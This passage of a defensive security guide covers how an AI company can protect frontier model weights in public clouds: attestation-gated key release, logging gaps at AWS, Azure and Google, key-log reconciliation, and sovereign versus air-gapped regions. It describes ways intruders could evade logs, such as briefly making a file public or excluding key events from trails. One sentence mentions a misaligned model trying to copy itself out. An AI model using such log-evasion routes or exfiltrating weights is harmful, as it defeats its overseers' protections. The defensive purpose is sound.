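7. It checks that the container image (the packaged program that runs the model) is on a signed list.
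8. It checks the rules for this particular key. A server approved to run a public chatbot shouldn't receive the key to an unreleased model.
9. The verifier passes the request and the report to a key deposit service, which the customer runs. The deposit service checks the report again, encrypts the weights key to the server's public key and sends it back.
10. The server decrypts the key in protected memory, fetches the encrypted weights from the bucket and decrypts them there.

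The provider's storage and key services never receive the key. A thief with an administrator's credentials can copy the encrypted file and launch machines, but a machine running the thief's software won't pass step 5. A snapshot of the server's memory taken by the host software contains only ciphertext.

### When the release should fail

If someone changes the firmware or the kernel in the startup image, the measurement changes and the verifier withholds the key. Legitimate updates change the measurement too, so the company has to approve each new image before deploying it. It also has to remove old images from the approved list. Otherwise a thief could start an old version that still passes every check and break in through a flaw the company has since fixed.

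The measurement covers only what the processor or the measured software records. In the default C8s setup, the launch measurement does not include container images that a machine downloads after it starts. To cover these images, Asad and colleagues measure either the list of permitted images or the public key of the customer who signs them. The protected machine then refuses any other image.

Startup scripts leave a similar gap, because an intruder can change the script without changing the measured image. Memory encryption doesn't protect against commands that the machine runs. The approved image must therefore ignore scripts from the control plane, contain no agent that takes remote commands, and have no account that can log in at the serial console.

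The verifier must explicitly check for debugging mode and refuse any report that shows debugging is permitted. AMD's and Intel's processors let whoever launches a confidential machine permit debugging, and the host software can then read the machine's memory. The report records this setting separately from the measurement, so an approved image has the same measurement whether or not debugging is permitted. For Intel's processors, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a field in the report that records the machine's attributes so that a verifier can check its security settings. The basic checks on the report that Asad and colleagues list for their verifier don't mention the debugging setting, so a company adopting their design should ask where it is checked.

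Before trusting the arrangement with the real key, the company should put a dummy key behind the same rules and request it from:

- an ordinary virtual machine with no memory encryption
- a confidential machine with one changed file in its startup image
- the approved image with debugging permitted
- an approved image that the company has since withdrawn
- a program that sends a copy of yesterday's valid report

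All five requests should fail, and a request from a correctly started model server should then succeed. If the request with one changed file succeeds, the measurement doesn't cover that file.

### Who must run the verifier

The verifier determines which machines get the weights, so the company must run it, or at least run the last check before the key is released. If the provider runs it, an intruder who controls the provider's services could make it approve any machine.

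Microsoft offers a verifier called Microsoft Azure Attestation, which customers may use or replace. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that it runs in protected hardware and can attest itself, but that its code is closed. Customers can only compare its measurement with a value that Microsoft gives them, so they still rely on Microsoft.

In C8s, the verifier runs in the cluster as its own confidential machine. The company's operator checks the verifier's report by hand once, when setting up the cluster, and every later check depends on that one. A compromised verifier could issue false identities, but it wouldn't get the weights key, because the deposit service checks each report itself and encrypts the key to the requesting server. The deposit service should therefore run outside the provider's cloud.

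Some companies use key services that can release a key to a caller they recognize but can't encrypt it to a new public key. Asad and colleagues say this is common among cloud key services. In their fallback, the verifier collects the key and passes it on, which briefly exposes the key in the verifier's memory. An intruder who stays in the verifier would see every key that passes through.

The list of approved measurements needs as much protection as the key, because anyone who can add an entry can approve their own machine. The company should require two people to sign each change with hardware keys, and the signing shouldn't depend on the cloud's identity system. If it did, someone with a forged token could approve a malicious image and then receive the key through the normal release process.

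This arrangement also reduces availability. If the C8s verifier goes down, existing servers keep running until their certificates expire, but new ones can't join. Asad and colleagues recommend running two copies. If every copy fails at once, the verifier's signing key is lost, and the operator has to repeat the manual check and issue new certificates. An outage of the deposit service likewise stops new servers from getting the weights key.

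### What customers can verify in public clouds

The steps above assume that the company knows what every approved measurement stands for. Eisoldt and colleagues tested that assumption on the three largest clouds by examining how each provider builds its confidential machines, which parts the hardware measures, and whether a customer could reproduce the measurement from published code.

| Service | What customers could verify | What they had to take on trust |
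|---|---|---|
| Azure machines on AMD | The operating system, if they trusted Microsoft's layer beneath it | Microsoft's firmware and the layer between the machine and the hardware |
| Azure containers on AMD | The container rules, if they trusted the software enforcing them | The operating system and the agent that enforces the rules |
| AWS machines on AMD | The firmware, which is open source | The operating system |
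| Google Cloud machines on AMD | Only that the firmware matched Google's published value | The firmware and the operating system |
| Google Cloud machines on Intel | The operating system, if they trusted Google's firmware | The firmware |

None of the five let customers verify everything they had to trust. Azure's layer also stored the hardware report it requested at startup, so a customer couldn't obtain a fresh report with a new nonce. The freshness check in step 2 wouldn't work as described on Azure.

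AWS's firmware was the only one that customers could rebuild and compare, but the measurement covered only the firmware. AWS altered each customer's image with a closed tool before launch, and customers couldn't export the altered image. AWS offers a virtual security chip that can measure the operating system, but the chip runs outside the protected machine, under AWS's hypervisor.

A measurement of the firmware alone is close to useless for deciding whether to release a key. A thief could start the same kind of AWS machine with a different operating system and present the same measurement. A company that released the key to its model weights on that evidence would be giving it to almost any confidential machine on AWS.

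Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, these services are superfluous, because confidential computing is meant to spare customers from trusting the provider. That is fair if the provider is the attacker, but too harsh otherwise. An intruder with a stolen signing key can make management calls in the company's name, but the key doesn't let them replace the provider's firmware. If the hardware measures the operating system, even through the provider's firmware, the intruder still has to attack that firmware or get into an approved machine.

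They suggest several reasons for the gaps. Laws such as the US CLOUD Act can compel providers to disclose data, and providers may have technical reasons to supply the firmware themselves. Many buyers are also content to trust the cloud and want protection from business partners who share a computation.

The study describes the services as of early 2025. Microsoft was then developing an open-source version of its layer but hadn't yet put it into these services, and Eisoldt and colleagues left out Azure's Intel machines because they were still in preview. So a company should check, for the exact machine type it plans to rent, whether it can compute the expected measurement itself, from files it has, for everything that runs before the weights arrive.

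### Keep the key away from the cluster's control plane

In a managed Kubernetes cluster, the provider also runs the cluster's control plane. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and Asad and colleagues point out that the cluster's central server can always read them in plaintext. Popular add-ons encrypt Secrets in code repositories or fetch them from an outside store, but the central server still handles the plaintext. If the key that decrypts the model weights is stored as a Secret, an intruder in the cluster's control plane can read it.

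C8s instead sends the key straight into the protected memory of an approved pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes starts together. The cluster's control plane still decides where each pod runs, but it never handles the key. The control plane could also try to start a malicious container beside the model server, so C8s checks every new container against a signed list and refuses any that isn't on it. By default, each pod is its own protected machine, and software inside the pod makes this check. If a whole server is one protected machine, a program on the server makes it. An intruder can't add their own server to the cluster either, because it would have to pass attestation.

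| | One protected machine per server | One protected machine per pod |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between pods | Ordinary Linux isolation, which a kernel flaw could break | Separate encrypted memory |
| Accelerators | Several pods can share one | Each pod needs its own, or a whole partition of one |
| Extra cost | Low | A few hundred megabytes of memory per pod, and tens of seconds to start on managed clusters |

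Model servers that fill whole machines work with either choice. The extra startup time is small compared with the time needed to load a terabyte of weights, and separate memory protects those weights from a flaw in a minor service on the same server.

The company should also have an administrator try to run a command through Kubernetes inside a test pod that is already running, because the check on new containers applies only when a container starts. If the command works, anyone who controls the cluster's control plane can do the same in a container that holds the decrypted weights.

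C8s also depends on the cloud that hosts it. Asad and colleagues name AWS as a possible host for its pods, and their design assumes a launch measurement that covers the whole startup sequence. Eisoldt and colleagues found that the measurement on AWS covered only the firmware. Unless AWS has changed this, a company should ask Confidential.ai how C8s verifies the operating system on AWS before it releases a key.

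### Accelerators and physical attacks

While the model runs, its weights are mostly in the accelerators' memory. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips have a confidential mode that shields this memory from the host software and encrypts data moving between the accelerator and the CPU. The accelerator can produce its own attestation, but the mode works only with a CPU that supports confidential computing, and trust in the attestation also depends on that CPU.

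On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification both depend on the processor's protected environment. If an intruder breaks that environment, the accelerator doesn't provide an independent defense. Thiergart and colleagues identify this dependence as a gap in their draft standard for the highest security level.

The draft calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory, so that even a host with full privileges can't override that control. Each would keep its keys in a secure element that the host can't read. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would cut off the host's access before decrypting it. An intruder might still leak the weights by combining operations that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues say current products have no mechanism to prevent this, and point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't trust the processor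 and checks the sequence of tasks. They warn that such hardware features take years to develop, so a company can't solve the problem this year just by buying new hardware.

Commercial confidential computing also does not guarantee protection against physical attacks. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks that insert a device between the processor and its memory and cost less than $1,000. Recent physical attacks have also extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. According to the AMD primer by Asad and colleagues, researchers chained firmware flaws to extract a root secret from the first generation of processors with AMD's current protection, which let them forge reports for those processors. A verifier can refuse reports from that generation.

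These attacks matter even if the provider guards its buildings well, because an attestation report identifies the software and the chip but not the building. A thief could copy the company's approved image and encrypted weights, run the image on a server at home, and pass every check. The key would then be in the memory of a machine the thief can open up.

On AWS, a verifier can make this harder. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that AWS's AMD machines sign their reports with a key that AMD issues for AWS, and a verifier can require that key. Azure's and Google's AMD machines sign with a key specific to each chip, which doesn't show who owns the chip. Customers rarely know in advance which chips they will get, so a list of approved chips is hard to maintain.

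Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the processor's report with evidence from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. They built a prototype on Google Cloud's Intel servers, where the company rents the whole physical machine. A server in the thief's home would lack the provider's evidence and fail the check. The method assumes that the provider won't tamper with its own hardware because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. It therefore protects the weights from physical tampering by anyone except the provider's own staff.

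## Collect logs that would show misuse of the control plane

Encryption can stop a thief from reading a stolen disk, but the company also needs to know if someone copied it or tried to. By default, all three providers log changes to a customer's resources but not reads of the weights file.

### What each provider records by default

| Record | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change resources or permissions | On, 90 days | On, 90 days | On, 400 days |
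| Calls that only look up settings | Complete only if the customer sets up a trail | Usually missing | Off |
| Reads of stored files | Off | Off | Off |
| Use of encryption keys | On | Off | Off |

AWS keeps a separate free event history for each region, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, so a search in the company's home region would miss a disk copy that someone made in another region. For a longer or more complete record, the company can set up a trail, which delivers events to a storage bucket that the company controls.

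Azure records who created a resource only in the activity log and deletes each entry after 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Reads of stored data and keys go in separate resource logs, which Azure doesn't collect until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings and resource logs* says each resource needs its own setting.

Google Cloud divides its audit records into four logs. According to Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers can't turn off the Admin Activity and System Event logs. The Policy Denied log, which includes refusals by a service perimeter, is also on by default. The Data Access log is off by default for everything except BigQuery, Google's analytics database. Once a company turns it on, Google keeps its records for 30 days unless the company chooses a different period. The 30-day figure comes from Crucial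 Exams' *GCP Professional Cloud Architect Practice Question*, a study aid, so the company should confirm it in Google's list of quotas and limits.

Ninety days is about half of the six-month minimum that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended.

Turning a log on can still leave gaps:

- **AWS:** The company has to add each type of resource separately. AWS's *Logging data events* lists bucket files and the direct interface to snapshots as different types, so a company that logs only the bucket won't see a thief read the weights from a snapshot. Trails can also record only writes, which would catch someone replacing the weights but not someone copying them.
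- **Google Cloud:** Reads of public files leave no audit log. An intruder who can edit the bucket's access policy could make the file public, download it anonymously and make it private again. The only trace would be the policy changes in the Admin Activity log.
- **Google Cloud again:** Google may remove a person's email address from the record of a read that it refused, so a thief's early attempts may appear without a name.
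- **Azure:** Exporting logs from a management group, which is a set of subscriptions, misses some events from individual services. Microsoft advises customers to accept duplicates rather than lose events, which means exporting from each subscription too.

The system that checks the password, such as Entra ID or the company's own login system, usually keeps the sign-in records. These records can expose a thief who signs in from an unusual place. An attacker with a forged token doesn't have to sign in, so a management call by an engineer who hasn't signed in for days deserves investigation. Matching management calls to sign-ins would be easier if providers followed the Board's advice to link all the tokens from one sign-in and show the link in customers' logs. Customers couldn't see that link during the Storm-0558 intrusion.

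### Notices of access by the provider's staff

Google's Access Transparency logs record what Google's staff do with a customer's data, and why. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, an entry also includes the employee's location, employer and job category. Cloudaware, a cloud management vendor, says the feature is off by default and that a customer who has turned it on must ask Google's support team to turn it off. This requirement makes it harder for an attacker with a stolen administrator password to disable the logs.

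Two of the exclusions listed in Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* matter for the weights. Access Transparency doesn't log accesses that the law forbids Google to disclose, or accesses by Google's standard automated systems. Google says the code for those systems must pass a security and privacy review by several people. The storage system that copies disks is presumably one of these systems, so a customer shouldn't expect a notice if someone misuses it.

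Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject an engineer's access beforehand. A Global Administrator has to turn it on. Microsoft says that unanswered requests expire after four days and that Azure records requests and decisions in the activity log or Entra ID's audit log. Emergencies, accidental exposure during troubleshooting and legal demands don't trigger a request. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm, listed the same exclusions in April.

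AWS logs its operators' actions in a central system run by its own security team, but it doesn't promise customers a copy of that log. AWS says customers can see in CloudTrail when its staff use dedicated support roles and when one AWS service acts in another on the customer's behalf. AWS also lists the services whose data its operators have no technical means of reaching, but the list doesn't include S3, the object storage where the company keeps the weights file.

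These notices could expose a curious employee or a careless support session, but are much less likely to expose a provider obeying a secret order.

### What an integrity check can prove

A thief with administrator rights may try to delete the evidence. CloudTrail has an integrity check for this, which customers can turn on. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how it works:

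1. CloudTrail computes a hash of each log file that it delivers to the customer's bucket.
2. Every hour, it delivers a digest, which is a file listing the log files from the past hour with their hashes.
3. It signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds for that region. Each digest also includes the signature of the one before it, so removing a digest breaks the chain.
4. The customer runs a command that checks the signatures and hashes and reports any file that is missing or altered.

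The company has to schedule the command, because turning on the feature only produces the digests. The command works only on files in their original location, so the company needs its own program to check copies kept elsewhere. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the steps for writing one.

CloudTrail's digest lists the log files it has delivered. If a thief deletes the log file that shows a shared snapshot, the integrity check fails because the digest still lists that file. The check would pass if an intruder inside AWS copied the disk without going through the software that creates log events, because every file in the digest would still be there.

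If someone can forge credentials, a validated CloudTrail log can't prove that particular credentials performed a particular action, although AWS says it can. CloudTrail would record the forged call under the impersonated engineer's name and sign the digest as usual. Azure's activity log and Google's Admin Activity log have the same weakness. Customers can't delete entries from either, which helps against a thief with a stolen password, but the provider still controls what the logs record.

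Here is what each record could expose:

| Record | Stolen customer credentials | Intruder in the control plane | The provider itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management calls | Yes, under the victim's name | Forged requests, but perhaps not commands sent behind the policy engine | Only if it uses the logged interfaces |
| Data reads | Yes, if the company turned them on | Same | Same |
| Sign-ins | A stolen password, but not a stolen token | Only through a missing sign-in | No |
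| Staff-access notices | No | Perhaps, if the intruder uses a staff tool | An individual employee, but not a secret order |
| An external key manager's own log | Yes, if the theft needs a new decryption | Same | Same |

Even forged requests can go unrecorded, as they did when Mollema's Actor tokens read a tenant's directory.

### Set up the logs and rehearse an alarm

**1. Turn on read logging for everything that holds the weights.** On AWS, the trail needs these settings:

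```
Bucket files       AWS::S3::Object       reads and writes, weights bucket only
Snapshot blocks    AWS::EC2::Snapshot    reads and writes, every snapshot
Management calls   reads and writes, with key service events included
```

On Google Cloud, the setting that logs reads of stored files is called DATA_READ, according to the security vendor Trend Micro. The key service needs this setting turned on too. On Azure, the storage account and the key vault each need a diagnostic setting.

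AWS charges extra for data events. If each model server reads the terabyte in 100-megabyte pieces, it creates 10,000 events, and a restart of a thousand servers creates ten million. Logging data events only for the weights bucket keeps other files from adding to that total. The snapshot setting should record almost nothing until someone misuses the direct interface.

**2. Copy the logs out.** The logs should go at least to a separate account with different administrators, and preferably to a system outside the provider's cloud. Azure can export them through Event Hubs, its data streaming service. On Google Cloud, a company that routes Admin Activity logs to another project has to create a log sink (a rule that sends logs to storage) in the destination project, or that project won't keep them. A copy outside the cloud won't include events the provider never logged, but it preserves the recorded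 events if someone later alters the originals.

The company should keep the copies for at least two years, given how late some flaws become public. It also needs a tool to search them. CloudTrail Lake, which older guides often suggest, has been closed to new customers since 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*.

**3. Alert on the calls in the inventory.** Some calls, such as sharing a snapshot or opening a serial console, are rare enough that every use should raise an alert. Model servers read the bucket all the time, so alerts on bucket reads should be limited to those from an identity other than the model servers' or from an unfamiliar network address, much as the State Department's rule flagged unfamiliar applications. On Google Cloud, a read of the weights from the address "gce-internal-ip" should always raise an alert, since it indicates a machine outside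 the company's organization.

The list should also include calls that weaken the logs. AWS's *Logging management events*, for example, describes an option that lets an administrator exclude Key Management Service events from a trail. The option exists because these events are so numerous, but a thief could use it to hide decryptions. The company also needs an alert that fires if the logs stop arriving altogether.

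Alerts will often come too late to prevent a copy. Microsoft says that activity log entries usually appear within 3 to 20 minutes, which is long enough to copy the terabyte inside a provider's network. The most serious alerts should therefore trigger an automatic response, such as having the external key manager refuse all new decryptions until someone investigates. Running servers would keep working, but a thief who had copied a disk and not yet opened it would be unable to decrypt it.

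**4. Rehearse with a dummy file and a dummy snapshot.** Someone should make every call in the inventory and write down whether a record appeared, how long it took and whether anyone responded. The rehearsal should also include:

- making the dummy file public, reading it without signing in, and checking that the policy change raised an alert
- deleting a log file from a test trail and running the integrity check, which should fail
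- pausing the export of logs, which should set off the alert for silence
- searching for a call made a year ago, to confirm that the company really keeps its logs that long

Holding one rehearsal at night without telling the on-call staff is a good idea, because a thief has hours to act if nobody reads an alert until morning.

### Compare the key manager's record with the provider's log

The external key manager's log is valuable because the provider doesn't write it. Suppose the company keeps the weights on AWS disks protected by its key manager. Between 02:00 and 03:00, the company's deployment system starts 40 model servers, and each attaches one disk. The company should then find 40 decryptions in CloudTrail and 40 in its key manager's log.

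| Servers started | Decryptions in CloudTrail | Decryptions in the key manager's log | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | The records agree |
| 40 | 41 | 41 | Someone used the key outside the schedule, with valid or forged credentials |
| 40 | 40 | 41 | AWS asked for a decryption that it didn't show the customer |
| 40 | 41 | 40 | A request failed before it reached the key manager, or the key manager's log is incomplete |
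| 41 | 40 | 40 | A server failed to start, or started without needing the key |

The third row is the most serious. An ordinary thief using stolen credentials would leave a record of the decryption in CloudTrail, so a request that appears only in the key manager's log suggests either a fault in AWS's logging or someone using AWS's key service through a route that CloudTrail doesn't record. The company should first rule out a delayed log file and a trail that excludes key events. If neither explains the extra request, the company should refuse further decryptions and ask AWS to account for it.

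Most mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as an engineer repairing a server by hand or a request that timed out and ran twice. The company can run the comparison for a few weeks to learn what is normal before it treats every difference as an emergency. It should match individual requests as well as totals, because if a server fails to start and a thief opens a copied disk in the same hour, all three totals could still be 40. Request identifiers and disk names would reveal the substitution if the key manager records them.

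The schedule has to come from a system that the provider doesn't run. Otherwise, an intruder in the control plane could add a forty-first server to the schedule, and all the numbers would match.

A company that releases its key only to attested machines can make the same comparison with the deposit service's log. Google customers can also use Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason to each request to use a key, though Google supplies the reason.

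Several kinds of theft would leave all three records in agreement:

- A thief copies the weights from the memory of a running server.
- A thief copies the file from a bucket that uses a different key.
- An intruder inside AWS's key service keeps a data key from a routine server start and uses it later on a copy of that disk.
- An intruder delays a scheduled server and has a machine of their own make the request in its place, under the same identity.

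The best remaining evidence of a theft from a running server is the server's outbound traffic. The company should log that traffic on network equipment outside the provider's control, if the traffic passes through any.

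## Choose between a shared, a sovereign and an air-gapped region

Some thefts would leave no trace in any log the customer can see, because the provider's software controls what is recorded. A company that can't accept this can move the weights to a region with a different control plane. In an ordinary, shared region, the provider's worldwide staff, software and identity system serve every customer. A sovereign region operates under separate legal, staffing or technical control for one jurisdiction. An air-gapped region has its own control plane and no network connection to the public cloud.

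The labels alone tell a buyer little. A provider could call a region sovereign because it keeps data in one country, even if engineers abroad can administer it. The answers to six questions are more useful:

1. Does the region have its own signing keys? If not, a thief who steals a key elsewhere can forge credentials for this region too.
2. Does it have its own identity system? Separate keys help less if an administrator outside the region can edit its accounts and roles.
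3. Who are the staff, and whom do they call when they can't fix something?
4. Who writes the software, and who decides when to install an update? An update to the host software can undo every other kind of separation.
5. What network connections does the region have, including those that carry only monitoring data?
6. Who owns the company that runs it, and which governments can give the owner orders?

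The company should also ask whether the region has ever run while cut off from the provider's other regions, and for how long. If customers couldn't sign in, start machines or decrypt disks during that time, the region still depends on the worldwide control plane.

### How AWS's European Sovereign Cloud answers

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026, with a first region in the German state of Brandenburg. Anyone can sign up, but customers need a new account because accounts from other AWS regions don't work there, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The table combines those answers with AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, and Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*.

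| Question | AWS's answer | What still connects the region to the rest of AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | A separate identity system and a separate root certificate authority | AWS doesn't mention the keys behind temporary credentials |
| Identity system | Its own accounts, IAM and billing | No link that AWS describes |
| Staff | EU residents working in the EU control daily operations | They may consult AWS specialists elsewhere |
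| Software updates | Local staff control the region and can use a copy of the source code in exceptional cases | AWS's global teams write the services |
| Network | Its own connections, from European providers, and its own domain name servers | Operational data, such as system metrics, may leave the EU |
| Owner | German companies whose managing directors are EU citizens | Amazon owns them |

The gap in the first row is worth closing before signing a contract. A root certificate authority vouches for the certificates that computers use to prove their names to each other, but a different system may verify temporary credentials. A separate identity system very probably has its own keys for this, and AWS should be able to confirm that easily.

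Mogull (2026), in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, called the new cloud a tremendous advancement but warned businesses that they need to know its limits. He is chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The separation seems to go much further than keeping data in Europe. It also covers what AWS calls customer-created metadata, such as role names, permissions and labels, from which an intruder could learn a good deal about where the weights are.

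The separation in management is weaker. One of the two managing directors, Stefan Hoechbauer, also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. AWS says that both directors must act in the interests of the German company, and that at least two of the five members of the company's advisory board will have no ties to Amazon. An outside auditor is to check the region against sovereignty criteria that AWS drew up. Customers will be able to read the auditor's reports, which should show whether the region meets those criteria but not whether the criteria are strict enough.

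### What separate signing keys buy

Separate signing keys help a company most when an intruder steals a key from the provider's main cloud, as Storm-0558 did from Microsoft. The stolen key should be useless in a region that has its own keys. Mollema gave the same reason in *One Token to rule them all* for thinking his attack (CVE-2025-55241) probably couldn't cross into Microsoft's national clouds.

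He also thought the attack would probably have worked between two tenants of the same national cloud, though he called this speculation. Separate keys keep out attackers from other clouds, but not those with an account in the same cloud. Since anyone can sign up for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, an attacker who knows of a cross-tenant flaw could open an account there and try to exploit it. The attacker could practice in an ordinary AWS region first, because the same teams write the software for both.

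Separate keys also protect the region only if its services refuse every other key, which Microsoft's mail software failed to do in 2023. A customer can test part of this by calling the sovereign region with a valid access key from an ordinary AWS account. A refusal is only weak evidence, since it may just mean that the region doesn't recognize the account. The test doesn't show whether the region would accept a credential that names a real local user but was signed with an outside key.

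The company can also undo the provider's separation of two clouds by using one staff login system for both, because an intruder who steals that system's signing key can then enter both. It may be more tempted to reuse its existing system in a new region, where sign-in tools may be missing. cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, a field report by AWS consultants who opened their first account there in February 2026, lists IAM Identity Center among the missing services. That is AWS's tool for managing staff sign-in across many accounts. A separate login system for the few people who manage the weights is a nuisance, but without one the company loses much of the separation it is paying for.

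To use hosted AI models in AWS GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for the US government and its contractors, every customer has to start in the ordinary cloud. AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains that the customer signs in to a standard AWS account linked to the GovCloud account, accepts the model's licence there, and then enables the model in GovCloud. This procedure does not give the standard account access to files in GovCloud. But because the two accounts are linked, a company using GovCloud should add the standard account to its inventory and find out what else that account's administrators can do.

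### What a separate region still shares: code, support and legal orders

AWS's global teams write the software that runs in the European Sovereign Cloud. An intruder who slipped malicious code into an AWS service could reach the region through an ordinary update, without any valid credential. The local staff control operations and might catch it, but AWS doesn't claim that they review every release. Their access to a copy of the source code is meant for emergencies, such as a political break between the United States and Europe. The copy would be more useful for keeping the services running than for finding a well-hidden change.

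AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem in the software that runs the model. AWS publishes container images for the region, including one with vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models. According to AWS, nearly all of these images have only "mutable" tags, which are names that AWS can point at a newer image. A company that downloads the same tag twice may therefore get two different programs, each of which would have access to the decrypted weights. The company should copy the image into its own registry, test it, record its hash and start its model servers from the hash instead of the tag. It then has to apply security fixes itself, because AWS delivers them by moving the tags.

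People outside a sovereign region can also influence it through technical support. AWS plans for its European staff to consult specialists elsewhere when they need to solve a problem faster, and says it will carefully design and monitor these arrangements. A specialist who only gives advice over the phone has no access to the systems, but the local engineer may run a command they don't fully understand because the specialist recommended it. A company should ask whether outside specialists can see a customer's screens or logs, who records the session, and whether the person typing has enough expertise to refuse a bad instruction.

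Legal orders are the hardest part to settle. Amazon is a US company, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 governs how US authorities can demand data from service providers, including data stored abroad. When AWS launched its European Sovereign Cloud, InfoQ (2026) wrote that significant questions remained about whether the cloud's separation could protect customers against such demands. The doubt applies to other American providers too. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* reports that Microsoft told the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee protection from access by US agencies.

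AWS reports that it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since 2020, when it began publishing the figure. It can hand over only data it can technically access, and it says its operators cannot access data on its machines or in its key service. The law lets it challenge requests that conflict with another country's laws. Requests for protected data in the European region must also go through local staff, who are bound by EU law.

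The record is good evidence about ordinary criminal investigations. It says less about the example workload, because nearly all of it comes from before the region opened, and few earlier requests can have concerned anything as valuable to a government as a frontier model's weights. The argument from technical ability is stronger, but it depends on where the weights are:

- AWS's claim doesn't cover object storage. If the company relies on AWS's default encryption there, AWS holds both the file and the key.
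- If the company encrypts the file on its own machines or puts the weights on disks behind an external key manager, AWS can hand over only ciphertext.
- On a running model server, AWS would first have to change its own host software. Whether a court could order it to do so is a question for the company's lawyers. The European staff would also have to install the change, knowingly or not.

Choosing a provider with headquarters in Europe may not remove the problem. AWS points out that the CLOUD Act covers any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, wherever its headquarters are. A European provider with an American sales office could therefore receive the same kind of order, although it would have fewer people in the United States who could carry it out.

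The same six questions apply to other separate clouds, including Microsoft's government clouds, the air-gapped systems that the big providers sell to defense customers, and clouds that a local partner runs with an American provider's software. In a partner-run cloud, the owner and staff may be fully local, so the question about updates deserves the most attention.

### What the sovereign region lacks

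The most serious gap for a company guarding weights is in the hardware protections. According to AWS's *How Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2) differs*, the European Sovereign Cloud supports none of these:

- AMD SEV-SNP, the processor feature behind AWS's confidential virtual machines
- Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments inside a machine for handling secrets
- NitroTPM, the virtual security chip that can measure the operating system

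A company there therefore can't reserve its key for attested machines, and has to fall back on an external key manager.

Losing attestation matters less on AWS than it would on a cloud with better attestation, because Eisoldt and colleagues found weak measurements in AWS's ordinary regions. The company's real choice may be between a shared region at another provider, whose measurements cover more of the startup sequence, and a sovereign region with a separate control plane but no attestation. The shared region protects better against an intruder who copies disks or reads memory, while the sovereign region protects better against one who has broken into the provider's worldwide identity system.

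Missing features can also remove ways for attackers to get in. The region has no EC2 Instance Connect, which gives engineers temporary login access to a machine. cloudonaut found that the region also lacked CodeBuild, the build service involved in the weakness that let Wiz take over an AWS code repository. But Security Hub, which collects security warnings, and Inspector, which looks for known flaws, were missing too. The company therefore has to redo its inventory of management calls for the region and can't simply copy its existing alarms. AWS adds services over time, so fewer may be missing now than when cloudonaut checked.

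Accelerators are the other constraint. AWS (2026) announced in May that its G6 machines had reached the region. Each has up to eight NVIDIA L4 chips with 24 GB of memory, or 192 GB in total. The example terabyte would fill at least six of these machines, or 48 chips, before counting memory for users' conversations. The chips would have to pass intermediate results over network links of up to 100 gigabits per second, so the model would answer slowly. Two machines with eight 80 GB NVIDIA H100 chips each could hold the same model.

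G6 machines are reasonable for serving a small model. For a frontier model, the company should ask AWS which larger machines the region has and how many it can promise in writing, since announcements of available machine types don't include quantities. Capacity Blocks for ML, AWS's usual tool for booking accelerators in advance, isn't available in the region.

Customers who only want to use a model can call one that the provider hosts, without managing hardware. AWS offers Bedrock in the European Sovereign Cloud and lists both GovCloud regions for several of Anthropic's models on Bedrock. This helps a bank or ministry that wants to keep its questions private. But for the company that owns the weights, every extra region that hosts the model is another place from which someone could steal them.

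SageMaker AI, AWS's service for training and serving customers' own models, also has fewer features in the European region. It has no automatic scaling there, so the company has to add servers itself when demand rises.

### An air-gapped network for frontier models

A sovereign region is still a cloud that customers manage over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for security level 5 is much stricter. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. It is intended mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research, whose best models would be worth more inside the company than on sale to customers.

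The draft prohibits all connections between the network and the outside world. The network can still cover several buildings, including offices in a city, if each building meets the physical requirements and encrypted links join them. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Inside this network are weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility. To change the program that serves the model, an engineer would go through roughly these steps:

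1. The engineer writes the change outside the enclave, because the draft bans interactive coding inside it.
2. The company tests the change and signs it cryptographically.
3. The signed program enters the enclave.
4. The accelerators check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned.
5. The model's answers leave through a connection whose hardware limits how much data can pass.

Sensitive operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them from the company's most thoroughly vetted group. Experiments that AI models write and run on their own stay outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. The draft also treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though it leaves specific defenses for later versions.

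An air-gapped region without the provider's control plane still needs software to start machines, assign jobs and decide who may do what, and the company has to run that software itself. The isolation is a large gain, because a thief can't use a phished password from a laptop abroad. But an intruder who got into the network and took over the company's identity system would have much the same power there that Storm-0558 would have had with a key to a cloud's control plane. Two-person approval helps only if that identity system can't forge the second person's approval.

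### What a bandwidth limit can prevent

In the draft, the limit on outbound data does the most to protect a file as large as the example weights. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to transfer at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the threshold, so the table shows the effect of different limits, assuming four bytes of text per token (a word or part of a word) and answers of 1,000 tokens.

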